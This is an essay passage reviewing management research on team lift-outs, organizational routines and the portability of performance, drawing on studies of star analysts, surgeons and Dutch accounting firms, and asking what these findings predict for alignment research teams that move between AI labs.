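# Team lift-outs and the transfer of organizational routines: what management research predicts for alignment teams that change AI labs

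## What a lift-out is and what a routine is

In a lift-out, one organization hires a working team, or most of it, from another. Investment banks, law firms and technology companies all recruit this way, and management researchers have studied these moves to learn what a team keeps when it changes employer. The members bring their skills and their familiarity with one another, but it is harder to tell whether they also bring their way of working. This matters a good deal for a research team, because part of its value lies in how it chooses problems and decides what counts as an answer.

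The donor is the organization that a person or team leaves, and the host is the one they join or found. Labour-market researchers often use a broader term than lift-out, comobility, for two or more coworkers who leave one employer and join the same new one together, whether or not anybody recruited them as a team. "Cluster hiring" is an even looser term. *An Examination of the Firm-Level Performance Impact of Cluster Hiring*, a study of 112 US law firms, treats the degree of comobility as varying between clusters, so a firm can hire a cluster of people who have never worked together.

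The standard account of the lift-out is *Lift Outs* (2006), a Harvard Business Review article by Boris Groysberg and Robin Abrahams. They studied more than 40 high-profile moves and interviewed team leaders in several industries and countries. They argue for hiring a whole team mainly because it can work well together sooner. Its members already trust one another and have settled their norms, so the host avoids the months a new group needs to develop both.

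Groysberg and Abrahams describe four stages in a successful lift-out. During courtship, the host and the team's leader decide whether the move makes sense and agree on goals, while the leader sounds out the rest of the team. In the second stage, the leader joins the host's circle of top executives, and Groysberg and Abrahams rank access to those executives above every other factor in success. The third stage is operational integration, which goes best when the team can start with clients, suppliers and industry standards similar to its previous ones. The last is cultural integration, in which the members have to earn credibility again among colleagues who never saw their earlier work.

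Interviews about prominent moves can describe how a move unfolds, but they cannot show that the same people would have done worse if hired one at a time. The article also defines success as success for the host's business. A team could pass through all four stages by gradually adopting the host's habits, which might suit the host very well but would end the team's own way of working.

### Routines

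The idea that an organization has a way of working beyond its members' abilities owes most to the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), they used "routine" to mean any regular and predictable pattern in a firm's behavior. They were arguing against a theory of production in which technical knowledge is like a set of blueprints that any firm can read. If that theory were right, any firm could make what another firm makes, and make it equally well.

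Nelson and Winter started from individual skill, which they defined as "a capability for a smooth sequence of coordinated behavior" (quoted in Foss 2002, *Bounded Rationality and Tacit Knowledge in the Organizational Capabilities Approach*). Practice builds a skill, and a skilled person exercises it without deliberating over each step. A routine is a firm's counterpart to a skill. Familiar signals set off a stable sequence of actions, and repeating the sequence preserves the firm's knowledge of how to do its work.

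Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, defined routines more narrowly as "multi-actor, interlocking, reciprocally-triggered sequences of actions". Landing an airliner is an example. One pilot flies while the other monitors. When the flying pilot calls for flaps, the monitoring pilot checks that the speed is low enough, moves the lever and confirms the setting. When a controller gives a clearance, a pilot reads it back. One pilot reads out each checklist item and the other answers. Someone watching only the flying pilot would see no evident reason for the timing of that pilot's actions and pauses, because it depends on what the other people are doing.

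A routine is a learned, repeated pattern of action in which several people each do a part. One person's habit is not a routine, however regular it is, and neither is a written procedure. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*, Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter (2005) hold that a routine consists of what people actually do, whatever their managers wanted them to do. They also separate two sides of a routine. One is like a recipe, with its inputs, operations and machinery. The other, social side is how people divide, coordinate and manage the work. For a laboratory that tests AI models, the recipe might consist of a set of prompts and the code that scores the replies. The social side would include who picks the prompts and who may declare a result wrong.

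Routines also differ in level. An operating routine serves a day-to-day task, such as sampling a client's accounts or running a standard evaluation. It can absorb a lot of variation without changing. A restaurant, for example, handles different orders every night, and Becker and colleagues do not count that as organizational change. A higher-order routine, such as the way an organization chooses, staffs and reviews its work, governs other routines. Procedures for developing new products are higher-order routines because their purpose is to change what the firm does. This distinction matters for lift-outs because a team's members may hold an entire operating routine between them, while the team's higher-order routines usually involve outsiders who stay with the donor, such as the executive who approves projects or the committee that allocates budgets.

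### Why routines are hard to move

Much of what keeps a routine going is tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not written down and may be unable to write down. *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* (Cohen, 2012) traces this to the kind of memory involved. People keep facts in declarative memory, which they can put into words. They keep habits and skills in procedural memory, which works fast, needs little attention and fades slowly, but is hard to put into words. A cyclist may struggle to explain how to stay upright, and people may have the same trouble explaining their part in a routine. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded from a laboratory experiment with pairs that each participant stores their own part.

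If that is correct, no one person holds the whole routine. Someone who moves alone takes only a part of it and loses the cues that came from colleagues, while a team that moves together keeps its members' parts and many of the cues. This is the main psychological argument for lift-outs. But Cohen notes that familiar tools also help trigger routine action, and a team that changes employer generally has to leave its tools behind.

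Because routines are forgotten slowly, people may also keep following them where they do harm. Cohen retells a story from the Cuban missile crisis in which Soviet soldiers were ordered to land unnoticed at Havana. They put on civilian clothes and walked onto the dock, but then defeated the purpose of the disguise by forming ranks and marching away, as their routine had taught them.

Colleagues also need to know who knows what. Transactive memory is a group's shared sense of this, which lets members divide and coordinate work. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compare it to separate computers that each store a short directory of what the others contain. Strangers fill in their directories from stereotypes. People who spend time together improve their directories by agreeing who will look after a subject, noticing who is better at it, and remembering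 who heard the news first. The theory began with couples, and in Wegner and colleagues' experiment, established couples remembered less when they were told who should remember which subjects. *Organizational Routines and Adaptability*, a dissertation on teams, argues that carrying out a routine together helps a team develop its transactive memory. A host that reassigns the members of a newly arrived team may therefore damage the transactive memory it paid to acquire.

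A routine works only if people are willing to do their parts as well as able to. Members of a firm disagree about pay, standing and who gives orders to whom. Nelson and Winter described a working routine as "a comprehensive truce in intra organizational conflict". The members may never have negotiated this truce. They do their parts as long as the arrangement respects their interests and status, and they are wary of changes that might reopen old quarrels.

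A lift-out puts two truces at risk. The team's routines depended on a truce at the donor, where, for example, the engineers who ran the computing cluster had come to accept the team's urgent requests, and that truce does not move with the team. The host has its own truce, and a team that arrives with different rules about who reviews whose work, or who can stop a project, threatens it even if the team's rules are better. The resulting resistance can look like a failure to learn, but it needs a different remedy, because more documentation will not persuade people who understand the new routine and dislike what it does to their position.

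Foss objects that Nelson and Winter use "routine" to cover too many things, including rules of thumb, memory, organization and incentives. They defended this by saying that these things are intertwined in practice. Foss replies that an analyst may still study them one at a time, and complains that the theory never builds routines up from the behaviour of individuals. This criticism matters for the study of lift-outs because a theory that places know-how in "the firm", without identifying which people or objects hold it, cannot predict what happens when some of those people leave.

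### Four possible carriers

A way of working might reside in the person, the team, the organization or the written record.

The argument that one person can carry a routine is that skilled people understand more than their own part of it. *Migration of key employees to competitors hinders organizational success* (2009), a report on research at Oklahoma State University, describes the theory that rivals learn about a superior firm's routines from the key employees they hire away, and then develop responses. For this to happen, one person need only describe a routine well enough for a competitor to respond to it, and running the routine somewhere else takes more than that.

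Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) argue that routines create connections between people, through which they come to share an understanding of what to do in a particular routine. On this view, the understanding depends on relationships within the team, and it should survive a move if those relationships do.

Firm-specific know-how has value only, or mainly, inside one organization because it depends on that organization's people, tools or name. Groysberg (2011), whose research found that star stock analysts tended to do worse after changing banks, holds that the organization often makes the individual successful. Part of the reason may be colleagues in other departments. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off*, analysts benefited from good portfolio strategists and from salespeople who made sure that clients knew their work. This evidence doesn't settle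 whether the advantage belongs to the team or the organization, because that depends on which colleagues move too. A lifted-out group of analysts might well leave the salespeople behind.

The written record includes papers, manuals, code and data. It is the easiest carrier of a routine to move, and in research much of it is public. But an example in Becker and colleagues suggests that the social side of a routine comes from whoever is using the record. French and German companies adopted the same written quality standard, ISO 9000. In France its introduction reproduced the existing lines of authority, while in Germany it strengthened the autonomy of skilled workers.

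Each possibility leads one to expect something different when people move.

| Carrier | Observation in its favour | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Someone who moves alone re-creates the practice with new colleagues, and moving in company adds nothing | The practice lapses whenever people move singly |
| Team | The practice survives when the group moves intact and lapses when the host scatters its members | Intact groups keep no more of it than similar people who move singly |
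| Organization | The donor carries on as before with replacements, while even intact teams lose the practice at the host | The donor loses the practice when the group leaves |
| Written record | Strangers reproduce the practice from documents and code | Strangers with the same documents end up working differently |

Most of the argument depends on comparing intact groups with people who move alone, and this comparison is easy to get wrong. Hosts seek out teams that already work well, and colleagues who dislike each other seldom resign together. If people who move together do better, the cause may be a selection effect, meaning that they already differed from those who move alone. A convincing study has to account for this, for example by measuring people before the move or by studying moves they did not choose.

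More than one carrier may well matter, with the recipe mostly written down and the judgement about when to depart from it mostly held by the team.

### Alignment research and the parts of an agenda

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as intended. Researchers train models to follow stated principles, look for the computations inside a neural network that produce a given behaviour, and test whether a model will deceive or cheat when it has an incentive to. Much of this work happens inside AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, because it often requires access to those models and a lot of computing power.

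An alignment agenda is a sustained line of such research with its own standards of evidence. It has four parts: a question, a method, an unwritten working practice and a claim on resources. For example, a group might ask whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer. Its method might be to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Its unwritten working practice includes which odd results are worth a week's attention and whom a researcher has to convince before the group believes a finding. Its claim on resources covers staff, computing time, access to unreleased models, and perhaps an executive's promise that all this will continue.

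These parts probably do not transfer equally well. Anyone can read a published question, and a competent stranger can copy at least the outline of a published method. Working practice depends on tacit knowledge and transactive memory, so moving as a team ought to help most with that part. The claim on resources belongs to the donor's truce, and the team has to negotiate it again with the host. Groysberg and Abrahams' emphasis on access to top executives fits this, although they had business units in mind.

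Agenda survival means that two years after a move, a staffed group still pursues recognizably the same questions by recognizably the same methods. The two-year mark is a convention that leaves time for papers nearly finished at the donor to appear, so that they are not mistaken for new work at the host. Outsiders can apply the test because questions, methods and staffing leave public traces. Working practices mostly do not, so an agenda could pass even after the habits that once made it productive were gone. The test also does not identify who or what carried the agenda, since a group of new recruits working from old papers would pass it.

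A team can keep up its output after a move without continuing its research agenda. Suppose the group that studied written reasoning moves to a lab whose managers need safety tests for a coming product. Its members are able and used to working together, and within a year they publish as much as before, but all of it is on product testing. A study that counted papers or citations would record a successful transfer, although the agenda had ended. Another group might spend two years rebuilding its tools and publish very little while still pursuing its original question. Most research on mobility measures performance by analysts' rankings, firms' survival or numbers of patents, so a finding that teams keep their performance when they move doesn't show whether they are still doing the same work.

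## Star analysts who changed banks on Wall Street

The best-known evidence that people keep more of their performance when they move with colleagues comes from Wall Street. A sell-side analyst works for an investment bank or brokerage, follows the companies in one industry, forecasts their earnings and recommends buying or selling their shares. Fund managers read this research and send trading business to the banks whose analysts they find useful. The job looks portable because an analyst who leaves Goldman Sachs for Morgan Stanley still follows the same companies and talks to many of the same fund managers. Groysberg and Nanda (2004) argued in *Can They Take it With Them?* that if even analysts have skills that lose value when they change employer, people in many other professions probably do too.

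### Movers and stayers

That paper was an early version of *Can They Take It With Them?*, which Groysberg, Lee and Nanda published in 2008. The panel data follow the same people from year to year between 1988 and 1996. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) gives the sample as 1,052 star analysts at 78 US investment banks. A star was an analyst ranked in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual list. The researchers judged a move by what happened to the analyst's ranking afterwards.

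Star analysts slip in the rankings even if they never change jobs, because someone near the top has more room to fall than to rise. A fall after a move is therefore little evidence that the move caused it, so movers should be compared with stars who stayed. This comparison can still make moving look more harmful than it is, because banks are most likely to bid for an analyst straight after an exceptional year, and a more ordinary year usually follows wherever the analyst works. But that bias should affect all movers, so it cannot easily explain why some kinds of move went better than others.

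Groysberg, Lee and Nanda sorted the moves by whether the new bank had better, equal or lesser capabilities than the old one, and by whether the star moved alone.

| Kind of move | Star's performance afterwards |
|---|---|
| All moves together | Fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years |
| To a stronger bank | No significant decline in the short or long term |
| To an equally strong bank | Fell, but only for two years |
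| To a weaker bank | One of the two most pronounced declines |
| Alone | One of the two most pronounced declines |
| With other team members | No significant decline in the short or long term |

The rows overlap because everyone who moved with a team also went to a stronger, equal or weaker bank. If teams tended to choose strong banks, their good results are partly due to those banks.

Stars who moved to stronger banks showed no significant decline in performance either, which complicates the case for teams. An analyst who moves alone has to work with strangers and adapt to their habits. If a star's performance depended on routines shared with particular people, it should fall after such a move, even if the new colleagues were good. Unless most of these stars brought their teams, it seems that a star needs good support and can get it from either old colleagues or well-equipped new ones. The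 advice in MIT Sloan Management Review is consistent with this, since it holds that a bank that surrounds its stars with equally good colleagues gets better work from them and loses fewer of them.

How much an analyst's performance declined also depended on which bank the analyst left. *Chasing Stars*, Anand's (2012) review of Groysberg's book on this research, reports that the declines were smallest for analysts who left Credit Suisse First Boston or Salomon Brothers, which encouraged portability. They were largest for analysts who left Merrill Lynch or Goldman Sachs, which had elaborate training programmes and took care that analysts fitted the culture. Some banks built networks of junior analysts, sales representatives, brokers and traders around their analysts, while others spent little on them beyond their pay. The difference in declines is a good reason to think that part of a star's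 performance is firm-specific. If performance depended only on personal skill, analysts leaving Salomon and Goldman should have declined equally, unless the two banks attracted different sorts of people to begin with.

### What "no significant decline" leaves open

A study can find "no significant decline" even when there was a decline. Researchers call a decline significant when it is larger than chance alone would often produce in a sample of that size. Chance produces large swings in small samples, so even a substantial decline may not count as significant.

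Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of stars who stay keep their ranking over some period, but only 60% of those who move do, whether they move alone or with a team. If 300 stars move alone, 180 keep their ranking. Treating the stayers' figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects consistent with the data) runs from a loss of 4.5 percentage points to a loss of 15.5. It excludes zero, so the decline is statistically significant. If 30 stars move with a team, 18 keep their ranking, and the interval runs from a loss of 27.5 points to a gain of 7.5, which includes zero. A researcher would correctly report a significant decline for solo movers and no significant decline for team movers, even though both groups were 10 points below the stayers.

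Ruling out a shortage of cases as the explanation would require the number of team moves, the estimated size of the decline and a direct test of the difference between team movers and solo movers. Anand describes team moves as "not uncommon" but gives no count. The review does report "almost no decline" for stars who left with their teams, which suggests that the estimated decline was small and that the result does not merely reflect a shortage of cases. The evidence therefore favours a real advantage for team movers, though its size is uncertain and some of it may be a selection effect.

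### What clients vote for

*Institutional Investor* ranks analysts by surveying their customers. The survey goes to portfolio managers, investment officers and analysts at large money-management firms, according to *Why hiring star talent may undercut other employees and the company* (2018), an account by the business school IESE of research by Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro. Prato and Ferraro regard the ranking as the best indicator of an analyst's status, but they stress that status and quality are imperfectly correlated.

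The ranking partly reflects skill. Do and Zhang, in *Peer Effects Among Financial Analysts*, cite earlier research in which star analysts forecast earnings more accurately than others, picked stocks better and had more influence on share prices. But the ranking also reflects how well analysts keep in touch with clients. Do and Zhang describe how Jack Rivkin, head of equity research at Shearson Lehman, hired the ranked analyst Helane Becker partly to teach younger colleagues habits such as making 150 phone calls a month. Merrill Lynch ran seminars for its analysts with titles such as "Tips for becoming II-ranked" ("II" stands for the magazine's name).

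In a study by Brown and Hugon (2009) that Do and Zhang cite, forecasts by teams of analysts were less accurate than forecasts by individuals, but they came out sooner and moved share prices more. So a team might improve an analyst's standing with clients without making the analyst's forecasts more accurate.

Several of the results on movers therefore have a second interpretation. A star who goes to a weaker bank may lose the sales force that put reports in front of the voters, and could then drop in the ranking while writing research as good as before. A team that moves intact can keep answering its clients' questions during the first difficult months. Women, who made up 18% of Groysberg's sample, showed no significant decline when they moved. Anand's review connects this with the relationships they had built outside the bank with the media, company managers and institutional investors. Institutional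 investors vote in the ranking, so the women may have kept their votes by keeping those relationships. In IESE Insight's *Transferable skills?*, Groysberg adds that women chose their new employers more carefully, considering cultural fit and whether the firm measured performance objectively. That could explain their results even without any difference in networks.

A ranking also cannot show whether an analyst's routines survived. When a company reports its earnings an hour before the market opens, a bank might have a junior analyst update the forecast, the star decide what the surprise means, and a salesperson call the clients who own the shares. If the star and the junior analyst move together, they still know their parts and need only a new salesperson. If the star moves alone, the new bank may supply a junior analyst and a salesperson who do everything in a different order. Clients who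 still get a useful call before the market opens have no reason to change their votes.

Forecast accuracy is a better measure of the research itself, and it too depends on other people. Gao, Ji and Rozenbaum (2018), cited by Do and Zhang, found that the quality of analysts' forecasts varies with the quality of the associates who work under them. Those associates could come along in a lift-out. But Do and Zhang also cite evidence that analysts benefit from a bank's own macroeconomists and, when they cover companies in financial distress, from its research on corporate debt. Analysts also forecast more accurately once the companies they follow start borrowing from a bank affiliated with their employer. A departing team of equity analysts would lose these advantages.

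### Starting a practice and strengthening one

A bank may hire a star biotechnology analyst to build a practice from nothing or to strengthen a group it already has. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (Groysberg and Lee, 2009) calls the first exploration and the second exploitation. Stars hired to strengthen an existing practice suffered only a short-term drop in performance. Stars hired to build a new one suffered both a short-term and a long-term drop, although they could preserve some of their performance by bringing a group of colleagues from their old bank.

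Preserving some of it is a weaker result than the 2008 article's finding of no significant decline among analysts who moved in teams. The findings are compatible if many of the teams in that article joined established practices or stronger banks. Four biotechnology analysts who arrive together at a bank with no biotechnology practice can still work with one another, but the bank's salespeople do not know the sector, and its clients are used to getting their biotechnology research elsewhere. The team cannot fix this alone and has to wait for the rest of the bank to catch up.

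Groysberg and Lee single out exploration, where a bank hires a star to build a new practice, when they describe what colleagues who move with the star contribute. These colleagues should matter most there, because an established practice already has people who know the sector, and familiar colleagues add less to it.

An AI lab that hires alignment researchers may also be starting a line of work or adding to one. If the researchers are like the analysts, moving with colleagues should help them most when the lab is starting from nothing, but even a full team should expect to lose some performance if the lab has no engineers who know how to run the team's kind of experiment. Joining an existing group looks safer for the researchers' performance but could well be riskier for their agenda, because the group has its own questions and methods, and the newcomers may recover their productivity by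 adopting them.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, tested the common assumption that freelancers perform equally well wherever they work. They studied American heart surgeons, many of whom operate at more than one hospital during the same period. They measured performance by patient mortality, which is harder to influence by lobbying than the client votes used to rank analysts. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently performed there, but recent operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement.

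If practice improved only a surgeon's individual skill, operating at one hospital should improve the surgeon's results at every hospital. Operating repeatedly at one hospital presumably also makes a surgeon familiar with its nurses, anaesthetists, equipment and procedures. Studying surgeons avoids a difficulty in the analyst research, because the surgeons had not changed employers and researchers can compare the same surgeon at two hospitals at nearly the same time.

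The causation could partly run the other way, since a hospital may send more patients to surgeons who do well there. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the team from that of the organization, because a surgeon who goes to operate at another hospital leaves both behind. Separating the two would require studying surgeons who took their operating teams with them.

A later and much larger study fits Huckman and Pisano's finding. Shroyer and colleagues examined more than 540,000 bypass operations in *Single Versus Multi-Center Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes*. Surgeons who worked at a single centre had a ratio of actual deaths to the number expected from their patients' condition of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.00), and did better than surgeons who worked at several. The study is weaker evidence about portability, however, because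 it compares different surgeons, and those who work at several hospitals may differ in experience or in the kind of practice they belong to.

### What the host gets

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that the stock market reacted badly when a bank hired a star, and worse when the star came from a bank with better capabilities. Groysberg and Lee found a negative reaction to both exploration and exploitation hires, with larger losses for exploration hires. Groysberg and Nanda found no clear reaction when a bank lost a star.

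Perhaps investors understood that part of a star's performance would stay at the old bank. That would fit the pattern, since they reacted worst to the hires after which stars did worst. But a share price also reflects what the bank pays. Even a star who performs as well as before lowers the bank's value if the bank overpaid, and offers could be enormous. Do and Zhang mention a reported $25 million offer from Goldman Sachs to lure Jack Grubman from Salomon Smith Barney. They also cite Clarke and colleagues (2007), who found that banks that acquired stars gained market share in the star's industry relative to banks that lost them. A hire can bring in business and still cost more than it earns, so the market's reaction is poor evidence of how well skill transfers. Groysberg and colleagues add that the stars tended not to stay long, which gave the new bank less time to recover its money.

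Hiring a star may also hurt the performance of analysts already at the bank. In *Starstruck* (2018), Prato and Ferraro studied analysts whose banks hired someone from outside between 1996 and 2007, and measured how profitable these incumbents' stock recommendations were before and after the hire. The higher the newcomer's status, the more the incumbents' recommendations deteriorated, though the effect was weaker for incumbents who had high status themselves. Prato and Ferraro argue that a star takes resources that colleagues would otherwise have had and passes on too little knowledge to make up for it, and that high-status incumbents are better able to defend their share.

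Do and Zhang reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 279,899 observations from 1994 to 2017. After a star arrived, the incumbents' forecasts became 5.6% more accurate and their odds of entering the *Institutional Investor* ranking rose by 33%. Because an improving bank might both attract stars and get better work from everyone else, Do and Zhang checked whether incumbents had already been doing better before the star came, and found no significant sign of it. The conclusion also held when they used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect whether a star arrives without otherwise affecting the incumbents. Their instrument was the number of stars at other banks who were at a likely age to move and had once worked with someone at the bank in question.

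Differences in what the researchers measured may explain some of the disagreement. An incumbent might learn to forecast earnings better from a star and still give less profitable advice on shares, perhaps because the star now gets priority for the junior staff's time. But the findings also conflict on who is affected. In Do and Zhang's data, a star's arrival raised the odds of entering the ranking by 50% for inexperienced incumbents and by 23% for experienced ones. Prato and Ferraro found that low-status incumbents, many of whom are presumably inexperienced, fared worst. Neither paper resolves this conflict, so a host would be unwise to count on either a benefit or a loss for its existing staff.

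The number of stars the host already has also seems to matter. Do and Zhang found that the odds of entering the ranking more than doubled for incumbents at banks with few stars, but did not improve at banks with many. *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth*, a study of Wall Street research groups, found that groups benefited from high-status members only up to a point, even after allowing for individual performance. According to strategy+business, clients' ratings of research departments at leading banks such as Morgan Stanley fell once stars made up more than 44.6% of the analysts, while departments with less highly regarded analysts could reach 70% before ratings fell. Law firms seem to differ. Legal Futures' *Hiring elite lawyers only works for law firms “with other stars”* reports research led by Daniel Muzio in which star hires often lowered the quality of the teams they joined, but could succeed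 where the firm had other stars in the same area.

These results concern the arrival of individual stars, and a lift-out could either reduce or increase competition for resources. A star who brings junior analysts has less need to borrow the new bank's, but a team makes more claims on budgets and has more people to defend them. A team of alignment researchers would often be competing for computing time.

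Do and Zhang also studied the analysts whom departing stars left behind and found mostly insignificant effects. They suggest that colleagues keep at least part of what they learned from a star. But the remaining analysts' odds of entering the ranking were 32% lower when the departing star had covered their own industry than when the star had covered another, and losing a long-established star did more damage than losing a newer one. This evidence suggests that donors can usually absorb the loss of one star. A lift-out also removes the star's close colleagues, who are most likely to have learned the star's way of working.

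## Partners who left Dutch accounting firms, 1880–1986

The research on Wall Street banks contains little about firms that lose several senior people at once. Wezel, Cattani and Pennings (2006), in *Competitive Implications of Interfirm Mobility*, studied such losses across more than a century of Dutch accounting. They asked whether partners who leave a firm together take its higher-order routines with them. They could observe whether the firm the partners had left later dissolved, but they did not observe the routines themselves.

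Their inference depends on the idea that an accounting firm's success depends partly on how its partners run it. Many firms can audit a set of accounts competently, but they may differ in how their partners promote associates, divide up clients and check one another's work. A partner who leaves alone has to adapt to how others do these things, but several who leave together may be able to run a second firm much like the first. The old firm keeps its routines, but a competitor now has them too, so the old firm should lose business and be more likely to dissolve.

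Aime, Johnson and colleagues (2010) provide some support for the last step from another setting. In *The routine may be stable but the advantage is not*, they found that routines survived the loss of key employees but the advantage from them did not. The earlier steps are harder to establish. A firm that loses several partners probably also loses clients and experience, and either loss could cause it to dissolve even if the leavers copied nothing. A higher risk of dissolution is therefore evidence of copying only to the extent that these other losses don't explain it.

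### Following names from list to list

The Dutch accountants' associations kept membership lists, and the researchers could usually consult lists spaced about two years apart. Cattani, Pennings and Wezel (2002) describe the lists in their earlier paper, *Organizational turnover as endogenous precursor of industry dynamics and organizational dissolution*. Each entry gave an accountant's name, address, education and status as a partner or an associate. By comparing successive lists, the researchers could work out who had left a firm, whether former colleagues were working together again, and whether they had joined an existing firm or founded one.

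The 2006 analysis covers 676 firms, of which 518 dissolved. It divides their histories into 5,404 records, each for one firm in one period, so roughly one record in ten ended in a dissolution. The 2002 paper counted 1,920 firms, but that figure included sole practitioners, who have no group of partners to lose. The lists have an advantage over interviews about prominent lift-outs because they also cover obscure and failed firms.

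Wezel and colleagues counted a departure as a group exit when two or more partners left a firm and ended up working together, so their study covers comobility in general, not only lift-outs. It would also be hard to tell partners who resigned on the same day from partners who followed one another some months later, because the lists are so far apart.

Dissolution is a loose measure of failure. The lists do not show bankruptcies, so the 2002 paper counted a firm as dissolved whenever it left the market, even if it was prosperous and had merged with or been bought by another firm. Mergers became common from the late 1960s, but Cattani and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis without the later years.

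Accounting is otherwise a good industry in which to look for harm to donor firms. Opening a practice took little capital, and most clients were local. Partners also owned their firms, so the people who left had been making the decisions. The researchers treated each of the country's 11 provinces as a separate market, while acknowledging that provincial boundaries match real markets only roughly.

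### What the models found

The analysis estimates a hazard, the rate at which surviving firms dissolve. Each characteristic in the model multiplies the hazard by some factor. A positive coefficient means the characteristic is associated with a higher risk of dissolution, and a negative one with a lower risk.

Wezel and colleagues first separated partners who left in groups from partners who left alone. Group exits were associated with a higher risk that the donor firm would dissolve, as the argument requires. However, only the direction of this effect is usable, because two of the published figures are very hard to reconcile. The effect's standard error is so small that group exit should be one of the strongest predictors in the study, yet adding it raised the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by less than three points.

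They then considered how long the members of a group had worked together. If groups carry routines, groups with more shared years should carry more of them and do the donor more damage. The estimates agree. In the sixth model, the coefficient on the natural logarithm of one plus the joint years is 0.455, which makes the hazard proportional to

(1 + joint years)^0.455

This expression equals 2^0.455, or about 1.37, for a group with one shared year, and 10^0.455, or about 2.85, for a group with nine. The ratio is about 2.1, so a firm that loses the nine-year group faces roughly twice the hazard of a firm that loses the one-year group. If the firm that lost the nine-year group had a one in five chance of dissolving in a given period, the firm that lost the one-year group would have a chance of about one in ten.

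The logarithm makes early years count for more than later ones. Going from one shared year to three raises the hazard by 37%, while going from nine to eleven raises it by about 9%. This pattern is plausible, since colleagues probably learn most about one another at the start, but it comes from the researchers' choice of a logarithm, not from the data.

The next models distinguish groups that founded a firm from groups that joined an established one, and moves within the donor's province from moves to another province. The risk of dissolution was highest when a group founded a firm in the donor's province. The estimates for groups that joined established firms were not statistically significant.

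### New and established hosts

The theory gives good reason to expect this contrast. A new firm has no settled way of promoting associates or dividing profits, so its founders can use the one they know. Partners who join an established firm face the truce its partners have already made over these matters.

People acted on this expectation in a well-known case from the semiconductor industry. *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2009) describes how eight researchers at Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories failed to get their director replaced and then offered themselves as a team to his rivals. They came to think that another established company might constrain them in the same way, so they founded Fairchild Semiconductor instead. A group later left Fairchild to start a competitor, Rheem. Gordon Moore, one of the original eight, recalled that this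 group "took with them the 'recipes' for manufacturing we had developed".

In the Dutch study, the coefficient is 0.167 for groups that founded firms and 0.107 for groups that joined established ones, and these estimates do not clearly differ. As with the Wall Street teams, the lack of a significant effect in one group does not establish a difference between the groups. The study supports the claim that groups endanger their old firms when they start local competitors, but it gives much less support to the claim that groups joining established firms do not.

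American law firms provide better evidence of a difference. Using census records that link employees to employers, Campbell and colleagues found that a law firm suffered more when people left to start a firm than when they left for an established one. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for employees' observable quality, which matters because founders may simply be more valuable people. The published version, *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (2012), reports that high earners were less likely to leave than low earners, but more likely to found a firm if they did. Phillips's study of Silicon Valley law firms also found that founders' departures hurt the firms they left.

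Neither result shows that founders harm the firm they left by copying how it works. A group that starts a firm adds a competitor to the market, whereas a group that joins an existing firm makes that competitor larger. Founders also need clients from the first week, and these are most likely to be clients they already serve.

### Lost clients and internal disruption

The strongest reason for doubt is that the researchers had earlier found much the same pattern in the same industry and explained it without assuming that anyone had copied anything. In that 2002 account, by Cattani and colleagues, a departing accountant took away skills and client relationships, disrupted the routines of those who stayed, and sometimes added a competitor nearby. They thought the first departure might do the most damage, because it broke the truce among the partners and could set off other departures.

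In the 2002 estimates, a firm's hazard was about 22% higher when five accountants left than when one did. The increase was about 19% when the accountants moved to another firm in the same province and about 12% when they moved to a different province. The researchers tested this difference directly and found it statistically significant. Partners' departures also did more harm than associates'.

New firms had a much larger effect. When former members founded a practice in the same province, the donor's hazard was about 2.6 times as high, even after accounting for how many people had left. It was, if anything, slightly lower when they founded one in a different province.

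These results count against disruption as the whole explanation. Losing two partners disrupts a firm equally whether they open an office across the street or at the other end of the country, so if disruption were all that mattered, the leavers' destination should make no difference. This comparison of destinations is Wezel and colleagues' main answer to the rival reading, and it is a good answer as far as disruption is concerned.

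This argument is much weaker against the explanation that firms were harmed by losing clients. A shopkeeper in Groningen who has used the same accountant for ten years can easily follow that accountant to a new office nearby, but is much less likely to do so if the accountant moves to Maastricht. So lost clients should also do more harm when the leavers stay local. None of the patterns in the Dutch data cleanly separates the effect of copied routines from the effect of lost clients.

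| Pattern | If leavers copy routines | If clients follow leavers | If departures disrupt the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups do more harm than single leavers | Expected, because each member knows a part | Expected, because more clients go | Expected, because more posts fall empty |
| Groups with more shared years do more harm | Expected | Expected if long service brings closer ties to clients | Expected if veterans are harder to replace |
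| New local firms do most harm | Expected | Expected, because founders need clients and local clients can follow | Not expected |

The rival explanations overlap in practice. Tan and Rider's *Let them go?* (2016) lists lost business, disrupted coordination and the cost of recruiting and training replacements among the known harms to a firm that loses staff to competitors. A partnership that lost three partners in one year could have suffered all these harms while a competitor also copied its governance.

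Partners may leave because they can see that their firm is failing, and as owners they would be among the first to know. Departures would then precede dissolution regardless of what the leavers took with them. The 2002 paper tried to deal with this by relating each dissolution to departures recorded one observation earlier, usually at least two years before. That helps, but a partnership can decline for longer than two years.

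A partnership may also break up in stages. Suppose that three of five partners set up a new office in 1925, and the other two retire or join other firms by 1928. The lists would show a group founding a local competitor, followed by the dissolution of the donor firm, although the partners might have regarded it all as one agreed separation. Nobody could identify such cases from names and addresses alone, and including them would strengthen the association that the theory predicts.

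### A later test in Denmark

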